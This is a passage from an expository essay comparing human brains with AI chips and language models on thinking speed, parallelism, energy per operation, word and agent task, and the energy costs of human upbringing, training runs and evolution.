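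### Comparing the speeds of neurons and transistors

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. The book compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which even when unusually fast fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if one spike took 1,000 transistor operations to imitate, it argues, a machine could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. The arithmetic is

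10⁹ ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

Some critics objected that 1,000 transistor operations could not do the work of a neuron. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates, each made of several transistors, so 1,000 is far too low if it counts individual transistors switching. It is more plausible if it means 1,000 clock cycles, since a multiplication takes only a few cycles and thousands of circuits can work during each one.

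The comparison also assumes that a chip can run a single line of thought at its clock speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) had already argued that it can't. An A100's clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but the GPU takes about 30 ticks to read from its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to read from the next one. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,000 ticks. Erdil estimates that a multiplication large enough to keep the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these in a row, so it takes at least 20 milliseconds per token and produces at most 50 tokens a second.

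Erdil compared this with human reading speed and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which such models thought faster than people. He preferred to compare the total number of operations per second. That measure helps estimate how much work AI can do overall, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI can solve one hard problem. Models have also exceeded the limit of 50 tokens a second. In October 2024 Cerebras reported that its wafer-sized processor, which keeps the weights in memory beside the arithmetic circuits, could run a model of 70 billion weights at more than 2,000 tokens a second. *LLMs can be faster*, a 2025 note on the website gwern.net, argues that such demonstrations matter because an AI could think much faster than a person without being more intelligent.

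At Erdil's 50 tokens a second, a model with GPT-3's 1,056 steps per pass goes through about 53,000 successive steps a second, compared with about 100 for a brain. The difference is roughly 500-fold, far below the million-fold gap in speed between processor clocks and neural spikes. The two kinds of step are different, though, and nobody knows how many of a network's steps are equivalent to one step in the brain.

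#### Sharing circuits or building more of them

A GPU loses most of its speed advantage because it has far fewer circuits than a large network has weights. An engineer who works on AI chips calculated in the discussion under Erdil's post that an H100 would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits to give each of GPT-3's weights its own. That calculation used a peak rating that assumes half the numbers are zero, and without that assumption the figure is about 620,000. A brain has a physical synapse for every weight. In this sense AI hardware is already much less parallel than a brain, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, and its fast circuits make up part of the difference by each handling many weights in turn.

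The engineer thought that dedicated circuits for every weight could run a network about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that light crosses that area too slowly for one clock to tick more than about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that many separate chips, each with its own clock, could work on different layers. Both accepted that the design would need an enormous amount of silicon, and the engineer expected nobody to build it, because slower chips that share circuits among weights earn more money.

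Using more than the 1,000 or so GPUs that a brain-sized network needs can make it run faster, although Cannell doubted this and thought extra GPUs would only allow more copies of the network. If 1,000 B200s held the 10¹⁵ bits of weights, each would have 125 gigabytes to read, which takes about 16 milliseconds. If a million shared the same weights, each would have 125 megabytes, which takes 16 microseconds. Messages between the chips would add at least several microseconds to each step, so the network might run a few hundred times faster than on 1,000 GPUs, though not 1,000 times.

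#### Power density as a measure

One commenter, Max H, proposed comparing power density instead, because counting operations requires deciding what a neuron does. Below about 5 gigahertz, designers can usually make a processor faster by giving it more power. A fast processor releases about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is one millimetre thick, while a brain releases about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Max H concluded that hardware could run the brain's algorithms several orders of magnitude faster than the brain does. A critic who had called the book's claim about thinking speed "utterly false" withdrew the objection after reading this argument.

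The gap in power density between chips and brains depends on how much supporting hardware is counted. A chip needs memory, power supplies and a cooling system, just as a brain needs blood vessels. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts and takes up about 190 litres, or roughly 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, which is only about five times the power density of a 20-watt brain of 1.3 litres. Power density also doesn't determine the speed of thought on its own, because that speed depends on how much energy the machine needs for each step of thinking.

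### Removing one limit at a time

A machine may be parallel because many slow units can use less energy, be easier to cool or produce an answer sooner, or because the problem consists of many small, independent tasks. Imagining away the limits on energy, cooling and time in turn gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

If food were unlimited, neurons could fire at the rate that sends the most information, and each could do the signalling that about fifteen do now. A human brain might manage with five or six billion neurons instead of 80 billion. This estimate probably overstates the saving, since fewer neurons would also leave less room for synapses and the memories they store. A brain with free energy would still have billions of neurons working at once.

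Free electricity would change chips less, because they would still have to get rid of heat. Power rises steeply with clock speed, so a chip limited by cooling gets more done with many slow cores than with a few fast ones, whatever the price of electricity. Heat limits brains too. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a brain-like computer drawing 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and release about as much heat per unit of surface area as a GPU. At a billion steps a second, it would draw 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the sun.

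The essay offers this calculation as a reason to think that brains are slow to be energy efficient. But every step in the calculation uses the same energy at any speed, so a thought would take no more energy in the fast brain than in the slow one. The fast brain is limited by the rate at which it would need fuel and release heat.

GPT-3 would need many circuits working in parallel even if energy were free and cooling unlimited. Enthusiasts who cool desktop processors with liquid nitrogen or helium have pushed them to just over 9 gigahertz, compared with about 2 for a GPU. At 9 gigahertz, a circuit that performed one multiply-accumulate per tick would need 19 seconds to write a single token with GPT-3, so writing 20 tokens a second would take about 400 such circuits. Training GPT-3 required about 1.6 × 10²³ multiply-accumulates, which would take one circuit more than 500,000 years. Finishing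 in three months would take about two million circuits.

Those two million circuits would be useless if the work had to be done one step at a time, like Rivest's puzzle. They can share the work because the multiplications in a layer do not depend on one another, and because a developer can calculate the gradient for many examples at the same time. A commenter on *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* expected training on varied data to make use of almost any amount of parallel hardware, although the critical batch size sets a limit for any given task.

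Energy explains part of how parallel these systems are, but not why they are parallel at all. For brains, it may account for a factor of about fifteen in the number of neurons. For chips, energy and heat together account for a factor of about five in clock speed, and even without those limits, training a language model in a reasonable time would still take millions of circuits. The claim that parallelism mainly saves energy is therefore too strong for current neural networks. That could change if someone found a serial method that did the same work with millions of times fewer operations. Serial methods have a large advantage on some problems, such as Rivest's puzzle and the search for Ann's superior, but nobody has found a serial method with that advantage for recognising images or writing text.

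## Energy per operation, per word and per task in brains and machines

An Nvidia B200 chip draws 1,000 watts, as much as 50 human brains, but it can generate text for 512 people at once, so power alone is a poor measure of efficiency. Energy per unit of work is a better measure, though the result depends on the unit. Brains perform far more operations per joule than chips do. Language models usually use less energy than people to produce a word or a short answer, but their energy use is much closer to that of people on the long tasks now given to AI.

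### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp estimated the brain's efficiency from its power, its number of synapses and how often its neurons fire. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and its average neuron fires about 0.7 times a second. Each spike reaches all of the neuron's output synapses, so the low estimate of synaptic operations per second is

10¹⁴ × 0.7 = 7 × 10¹³

and the high estimate is ten times that. Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or between 0.29 and 0.03 picojoules for each one.

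Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with the ratings of 170 AI chips. Most fell short of even 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers came close to that figure or passed it. If current trends continue, the gap could close within a decade.

The B200's ratings work out to 1.1 trillion multiply-accumulates per joule with 16-bit numbers and 4.5 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure may be fairer to compare with the brain, since a synapse's strength seems to hold only about 4.7 bits of information.

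Chips in use perform fewer operations per joule than they are rated for. Qwen 3 32B uses each of its 32 billion weights about once per token, and a B200 running it used 0.151 joules per token at the largest batch size that Chung and colleagues measured. That is 4.7 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, or 0.21 trillion multiply-accumulates per joule. By this measure, the brain performs about 16 to 160 times as many operations per joule as a chip running a language model efficiently.

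The brain's figure is also uncertain. Using Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second lowers it to between 0.8 and 8 trillion operations per joule. Padamsey estimates that only one in five spikes releases glutamate at a synapse, and counting only those lowers Olin-Ammentorp's range to 0.7 to 7 trillion. That range is still several times what the B200 achieved with Qwen.

### What a synaptic operation is worth

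All of these figures count a synaptic operation as one multiply-accumulate. A synapse might do more than that, or the brain might need so many synapses only because each one is unreliable.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, so a multiply-accumulate counts as two.

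Carlsmith's preferred method starts with the number of spikes that reach synapses. He assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes a second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one floating point operation, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron to compute whether it fires. These assumptions give a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

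At the brain's 20 watts, Carlsmith's range works out to 0.5 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule, with a central estimate of 50 trillion. The B200 chip is rated at 2.25 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The brain could therefore be anywhere from less than a quarter as efficient as the chip to more than 2,000 times as efficient. At the central estimate, it is about 22 times as efficient.

Other ways of estimating the brain's speed widen the range further. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which would take about 10⁹ calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Scaled up to the whole brain, Moravec's method gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the neural network method gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives less weight to the network estimates, because the networks may do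 far more arithmetic than the job requires.

He also warns that no single number is "equivalent" to the brain. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary of the work, compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but the steel bridge doesn't contain 100,000 bricks' worth of anything, and a better design might need fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough to match a brain even if a much smaller computer could do so with better software.

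#### Skipping work that isn't needed

The count also depends on what happens when a neuron is silent. A chip usually multiplies every weight by its input, even if the input is zero, while a synapse does almost nothing until a spike arrives. If we counted every synapse 100 times a second, as we would for a chip, the brain would perform 500 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. Carlsmith lists this kind of counting among the reasons someone might prefer a higher estimate, but it includes operations the brain doesn't perform.

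Engineers have tried to copy the brain's method with spiking neural networks. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip adds the weight without multiplying. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, modelled how much energy this saves. They set the energy of one 32-bit addition at 1, which makes a multiplication 4 and a memory access 5. A multiply-accumulate with four memory accesses uses

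4 + 1 + 4 × 5 = 25

units, and adding a weight with three memory accesses uses

1 + 3 × 5 = 16.

The energy used for arithmetic falls by 80%, but the total falls by only 36%. A spiking network also has to repeat the calculation over many time steps. Over ten steps, its connections use less energy than an ordinary network's only if fewer than about 16% of the units fire at each step. The brain is far below that level, since a neuron that fires 0.7 times a second is active in fewer than 1% of 10-millisecond steps.

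#### Counting messages

If moving signals takes more energy than combining them, it may make more sense to compare how many messages brains and computers can send. The research group AI Impacts did this using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a supercomputer can follow the connections in a huge random network. *Brain performance in TEPS* counts every spike that reaches a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second per neuron, the brain traverses 18 to 640 trillion edges a second. The best supercomputer in 2014, Sequoia, reached 23 trillion.

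The speeds overlap, but Sequoia drew about 8 megawatts and traversed about 3 million edges per joule, compared with at least 900 billion for the brain, a 300,000-fold difference. This ratio overstates the brain's advantage over computers running neural networks. The benchmark requires a computer to read memory at random locations, whereas a neural network's weights are stored in long blocks that a chip can read efficiently. Sequoia could also run the test on any network, while a brain can only send signals along its own wiring.

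The table puts the estimates side by side. The brain's figures all use 20 watts.

| What counts as one operation | Trillions per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain: a spike that reaches a synapse | 3.5–35 |
| Brain: a spike that gets through a synapse (one in five) | 0.7–7 |
| Brain: a traversed edge, by AI Impacts' count | 0.9–32 |
| Brain: a floating point operation, by Carlsmith's range | 0.5–5,000 |
| B200: a 16-bit multiply-accumulate at the rated speed | 1.1 |
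| B200: a multiply-accumulate while running Qwen 3 32B | 0.21 |

Most plausible estimates of energy per operation favour the brain. But chips and brains need different numbers of operations to do the same job, so comparing the energy they use per word or per task is more useful.

### Energy per word

People speak at about 200 words a minute. In that minute the brain uses 20 × 60 = 1,200 joules, or

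1,200 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word.

At speaking rates of 100 to 300 words a minute, the brain uses 12 to 4 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with the 12 language models in the ML.ENERGY data, assuming two tokens per word, and found that the models used significantly less. For example, Qwen 3 32B at its largest batch size used 0.30 joules per word, a twentieth of the 6 joules the brain uses at 200 words a minute.

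Qwen uses less energy per word than the brain, even though the brain performs more operations per joule, because Qwen needs far fewer operations per word. At two tokens per word, it performs about 64 billion multiply-accumulates per word. A brain takes 0.3 seconds to produce a spoken word and performs 21 to 210 trillion synaptic operations in that time, or roughly 300 to 3,000 times as many.

Qwen's figure covers only the GPU. Google found that the whole system used 1.72 times as much energy as the AI chips, and the same ratio would raise Qwen's figure to 0.52 joules per word. The figure also applies only to a full batch. By the earlier formula, a B200 serving one person at a time would use about 20 joules per word, more than three times as much as the speaker's brain.

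Estimates for other models are also mostly below 6 joules per word. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.374 joules per token for a model with 120 billion weights, or 0.75 joules per word. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, or 0.7 to 14 joules per word, so the least efficient models would use more energy per word than a speaker's brain.

#### Whether all 20 watts should count

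The human figure covers all the energy the brain uses during speech, including what it uses to see, keep the body upright and regulate its temperature. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these activities belong in the total because a brain cannot switch them off.

We can instead count only the extra energy that speaking requires. If talking is like other kinds of mental effort, it adds about 5% to the brain's resting energy use, or 1 watt. At 200 words a minute that is 0.3 joules per word, the same as Qwen. The full 6 joules measures the energy needed to keep a speaker available, while 0.3 joules is closer to the extra energy used when a person who is already awake says something. A language model also has both figures, because its servers use power even when idle.

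Olin-Ammentorp cites evidence that people process about ten bits a second when they speak, and at a similar rate when they play video games or solve a Rubik's cube. Speech therefore doesn't seem to be an unusually slow way for a brain to produce results, which reduces the concern that it is a bad test because the mouth is slow. But nobody knows how much thinking happens without any outward sign.

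#### Reasoning models

The comparison changes when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user may never read. Qwen 3 32B's reasoned answers averaged 2,192 joules. If the user sees 300 words of one, the GPU has used

2,192 ÷ 300 = 7.3 joules per visible word,

slightly more than a speaker's brain, and including the rest of the system would raise it to about 13 joules.

Larger models may use much more. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and adjusted them to include the server and the data centre's cooling and power equipment. The typical reasoning answer used 4.7 watt-hours, or 16,900 joules, which is 56 joules per word for a 300-word answer. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours. They are not fully independent, because nine of the ten behind the 4.7 figure come from one study that modelled commercial services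 from outside.

However, the figure of 6 joules per word for a person describes fluent talk, and people take longer over hard questions. Someone who thinks for ten minutes and then speaks 300 words in a minute and a half uses 13,800 joules of brain energy, or 46 joules per word. The chat model should be compared with the fluent speaker, and the reasoning model with the person who stops to think. The reasoning model's advantage then depends mainly on how long the person would need.

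Reasoning is also not always a good use of energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) plots models' test scores against the energy they used per attempt. Of the 21 setups with the best trade-off between score and energy, 15 did not use a thinking mode. The number of tokens explained much of the difference in energy between setups, but the energy per token also varied by a factor of three to ten, so judging efficiency by token count can favor the wrong models.

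### Energy per question

Few AI companies publish how much energy their products use. The most detailed account comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They measured the machines that run Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. That is 864 joules, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds.

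AI chips used 58% of the energy, and idle machines that Google keeps ready for sudden demand used 10%. The rest went to ordinary processors, memory, cooling and power conversion. Counting only busy AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training, the networks that carry the answer or the user's own device. The median also does not show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models and used the average of the model that handled the middle prompt, so a few very long answers could not affect the result.

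Other estimates for ordinary chatbot questions are close to Google's. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain what it included. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) modelled large commercial services in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* and estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with the middle half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60. Bahi found that five estimates for typical chatbots, made by different methods, lay between 0.24 and 0.42. A 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours still circulates, but it relied on early assumptions about the hardware and the model.

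*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Model size affects energy use more than these differences in method do. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, cites measurements showing that Meta's Llama 3.1 used 114 joules per response with 8 billion weights and 6,706 joules with 405 billion. The brain uses those amounts of energy in about six seconds and nearly six minutes, respectively.

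A person would use more energy than a chatbot to write the same kind of answer. Typing 300 words at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes. In that time the brain uses 2.5 watt-hours and the whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 12.5. The chatbot's 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours is at most about a seventh of the brain's total and 3% of the body's. Of the comparisons here, this one favors machines most clearly, but it assumes that the chatbot's answer is as good as the person's and that nobody spends long checking it.

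For simpler tasks, the comparison between brain and machine depends on how the chip is used. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the brain, running on 20 watts, uses 2 joules for each. Carlsmith cites a neural network that does a similar task with 10⁹ operations, which would take a B200 less than a thousandth of a joule at its rated efficiency. But Bahi's database lists 0.0079 watt-hours, or 28 joules, for image classification, because the researchers processed one picture at a time. That is 14 times the brain's figure, though visual recognition uses only part of the brain's power.

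The figures for machines go out of date quickly, while a brain's power stays at 20 watts. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Over the same period, though, people began giving AI much longer tasks.

### Energy per agent task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It requests an action, such as searching files or running a program, receives the result, and selects the next action. Each round adds to the text the model must process, so one instruction from a user can lead to dozens of long queries.

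Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy behind his own use of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. He knew how many tokens he had used but not how much energy each one took. He started from an outside estimate that ChatGPT would use 40 watt-hours to answer a question with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 tokens of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, so he assumed that they also use five times as much energy. If x is the energy per input token, then

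100,000x + 530 × 5x = 40,

which gives 390 watt-hours per million input tokens and 1,950 per million output tokens. For input that the server had already processed and stored, he assumed a tenth of the input figure, again following the price.

Couch estimated that his median session, with 24 requests and 592,000 tokens, used 41 watt-hours. On a median working day, when he ran two or three sessions at a time for a few hours, he used about 1,300 watt-hours. He calls these estimates "napkin math". As a check, he scaled his energy use per dollar up to Anthropic's whole revenue and got about 85 megawatts, close to an outside estimate of the company's power use for inference.

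In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used eight weeks of his own logs to estimate the energy use of AI agents. His 1,138 prompts used 3.2 billion tokens, or 2.8 million per prompt. Estimates from three published methods range from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours in total. A central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, more than 400 times as much as an ordinary chatbot question.

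Couch's and Hausfather's estimates both depend on the energy needed to read text, and the evidence for that is poor. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports tests on A100 GPUs in which an output token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token with efficient software, rather than five times as much. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* assumes that an input token uses slightly more energy than an output token when the prompt is short. Agents read far more than they write, so both estimates could be much too high if reading uses as little energy as it did in the A100 tests. The energy used to reread stored text is just as uncertain, and no provider publishes it. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input, and this variation accounts for most of the range in his estimate.

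Direct measurements of agents exist only for smaller models. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that an agent running on a consumer device used about 3 watt-hours for each failed attempt at a programming problem. An attempt could last eight to ten minutes and involve 50 to 60 calls to the model. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs that ran one coding agent at a time and drew 1,406 watts on average. At that power, a ten-minute task would use 234 watt-hours. The server draws as much power as 70 brains to run a single agent, whereas a commercial service would share it among many users. The GPUs used only 56% of the server's energy, so figures that cover GPUs alone leave out much of the total.

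Failed attempts also use energy. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes dividing all the energy used, including on failures, by the number of tasks completed. If each attempt uses 150 watt-hours and 60% of attempts succeed, each completed task uses 250 watt-hours on average. People fail at some attempts too, so a fair comparison would include the hours they spend on failures.

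### An hour of human work

In an hour of work, a person's brain uses 20 watt-hours and their whole body uses 100. The table shows how long a person could work on the energy that each AI task uses.

| AI task | Watt-hours | Time at 20 watts (brain) | Time at 100 watts (body) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
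| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Agent prompt (Hausfather) | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Day of coding with agents (Couch) | 1,300 | 65 hours | 13 hours |

An agent that uses 150 watt-hours on a task uses less energy than a person's body if the task would have taken the person more than an hour and a half, and less than the brain alone if it would have taken more than 7.5 hours. Some programming tasks take a person a day or more and others take ten minutes, so whether the agent or the person uses less energy depends on the task. Bahi's range for the same kind of task, 60 to 290 watt-hours, puts the break-even time against the body between 36 minutes and nearly three hours.

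The body's energy use is the better basis for comparing workers, because a brain can't work without a body. Olin-Ammentorp also uses 100 watts for the body when estimating the energy of human learning. That figure leaves out the energy used for the office, the journey to work, and growing and transporting food. The figures for AI mostly leave out training and chip manufacturing. They also count electricity rather than the fuel burned to generate it, and a gas-fired power station burns roughly two units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it supplies.

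Having an agent do a programmer's work doesn't save the programmer's energy, because the programmer's body keeps using it while the agent works, often with the programmer watching. Couch's body uses about 800 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, and his agents add 1,300, for a total of 2,100. He would have to get over 2.6 times as much done for the agents to reduce the energy per piece of work. Hausfather's agents averaged about 3,000 watt-hours a day, more than the 2,400 that his body uses in 24 hours.

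## The energy cost of learning in people, evolution and training runs

The energy figures for agents and human workers mostly leave out the energy used in learning the job. A programmer needs about two decades of food and schooling before writing useful code, and training a large language model can use as much energy as a town does in a year.

Sam Altman drew wide attention to this comparison on 20 February 2026 at Express Adda, The Indian Express's interview event in New Delhi, held on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. He objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, according to Business Today (2026). "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and food and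 the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy a person and a trained model each use per answer, and said that AI had probably already caught up on that measure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*.

The estimates in the previous section support his claim about short chatbot answers, but they support it much less for agents. Comparing a training run with an upbringing takes more arithmetic.

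### Twenty years of growing up

A 20-watt brain that runs for 20 years uses

20 × 8,760 × 20 = 3.5 million watt-hours,

or 3.5 megawatt-hours. The whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 17.5. Both figures are rough, because a child's body is smaller than an adult's but spends a larger share of its energy on the brain.

The total depends heavily on what counts as learning. If effortful thought adds only about 1 watt to the brain's resting use, then 13 years of school at 1,000 hours a year take an extra 13 kilowatt-hours. The broadest estimate would also include the heating, transport and manufactured goods that a child in a rich country uses. The United States uses 94 quadrillion British thermal units of energy a year for 340 million people, which is 81 megawatt-hours per person, or about 1,600 megawatt-hours over 20 years.

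| What counts towards an upbringing | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for schoolwork | 0.013 |
| The brain | 3.5 |
| The body | 17.5 |
| All the energy an average American uses | 1,600 |

The energy a person's whole body uses is the closest match to the energy used in a training run, because estimates for training include the computers and their cooling but not the energy the engineers use in their lives.

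### What a training run uses

The most detailed public estimate for a recent large model concerns Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, started from 246 million hours of work by H100 GPUs. Each GPU draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average power during training is about three quarters of the peak:

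246 million × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 million kilowatt-hours.

Epoch's published figure is 310 gigawatt-hours, which is as much energy as 17,700 human bodies use in their first 20 years.

The weakest input is the number of GPU-hours, which Epoch inferred from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*, a Stanford report puts Grok 4's emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, less than half of Epoch's 154,000. If Stanford assumed the same emissions per kilowatt-hour as Epoch, its energy figure would be about 150 gigawatt-hours. An error of a factor of two would therefore not be surprising.

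Training Grok 4 may also have used an unusually large amount of energy for its time. Foxxe Labs, a company whose blog compares the training of brains and AI, cites a very rough estimate of 40 gigawatt-hours for training a model of GPT-5's class.

| Training run | Year | Gigawatt-hours | Equivalent 20-year upbringings (body) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.3 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 2024 | 21.6 | 1,200 |
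| A model of GPT-5's class | 2025 | about 40 | 2,300 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 310 | 17,700 |

The rows do not all include the same energy uses. The 21.6 gigawatt-hours for Llama 3.1 is what the GPUs alone would use at full power over the roughly 31 million GPU-hours Meta reported. Applying Epoch's other factors would raise it to about 39 gigawatt-hours.

Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so the largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more energy than Grok 4's. Their developers have not published the figures needed to confirm this.

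At the same time, Foxxe Labs cites estimates that the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year. Five years at that rate would cut the training energy for GPT-3's level of ability from 1,287 megawatt-hours to about 5, which is close to what one person's brain uses as they grow up.

Olin-Ammentorp made a similar comparison by model size. He multiplied the body's 100 watts by 25 years, about one human generation, and got 21.9 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. Many laptops can run a model of that size, but the leading models are far larger, and he describes an "extreme divide" between learning in brains and training AI. The number of weights is only a loose guide to training energy, though. Training Llama 3.1 took about 0.5 gigawatt-hours for every 10 billion weights, 24 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure, because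 developers now train models on much more text for each weight.

### The experiments behind a final run

These figures cover only the final run, which produced the released model. Before that run, a developer trains small versions to test ideas, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax.

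If Grok 4's final run took a similar share of xAI's computing, the total would be

310 ÷ 0.226 ≈ 1,400 to 310 ÷ 0.096 ≈ 3,200 gigawatt-hours.

That is the energy of roughly 80,000 to 180,000 upbringings. The figure probably overstates the energy used for a single model, because some of a year's experiments serve later models or other products. Spending is also an imperfect measure of energy use.

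Counting only the final training run, and not the experiments before it, can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

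### Replies to Altman

Few of Altman's critics disputed the arithmetic. Dagens' *ChatGPT boss criticized after controversial AI efficiency comments* reports that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want a world that equates a piece of technology with a human being. In posts collected in The Poke's *Uber tech bro Sam Altman said humans consumed so much more energy* (2026), Patrick Tomlinson argues that experiencing the world is the purpose of a life, not an inefficiency, and L. David Fairchild accuses Altman of slipping in the assumption that people are inefficient computers that need years of food before they become useful.

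These moral objections also bear on the energy accounting. Parents do not feed a child to get answers to questions, and the child would eat just as much without chatbots. A society that trains a model uses that energy on top of what its people need. The 17.5 megawatt-hours would count as a saving only if AI led to fewer people being born, which Altman did not suggest. A Futurism editorial, as relayed by Antena 3's *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman care ne arată cum gândesc miliardarii*, similarly argues that energy spent on people at least keeps them alive, and asks why AI companies do not publish their energy bills if the technology is so efficient.

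TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* also objects that Altman counts a person's upbringing but not the model's training. That would be a serious mistake, but he left out learning on both sides in the comparison he called fair. He mentioned food and evolution in reply to people who count learning only for the machine.

### Whether evolution belongs in the total

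Because of evolution, a baby is born with a brain that can already do a good deal. Foxxe Labs argues that childhood is therefore only the last, low-energy step of human training, comparable to the fine-tuning that adapts a trained model to a task. It also argues that the energy evolution used is practically incalculable.

Rough estimates of the energy used in human evolution depend almost entirely on whom to include. The narrowest estimate includes only one ancestor at a time. A single line of 100-watt bodies going back 300,000 years, to about when modern humans emerged, used 263 gigawatt-hours, a little less than Grok 4's final run. But natural selection also works through the people who left no descendants. If all hundred billion people that Altman mentioned lived for 30 years on average, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours).

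The nervous system is much older than our species. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the animals in our evolutionary history, from the first with neurons, performed on the order of 10⁴¹ operations. At 50 trillion operations per joule, the central estimate for the human brain, that would take

10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10²⁷ joules,

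or about 560 billion terawatt-hours. Photosynthesis sets a ceiling, since plants and microbes capture roughly 100 trillion watts of sunlight and animals live on what they capture. Over 600 million years that adds up to about 5 × 10¹⁴ terawatt-hours.

| What counts as evolution | Terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
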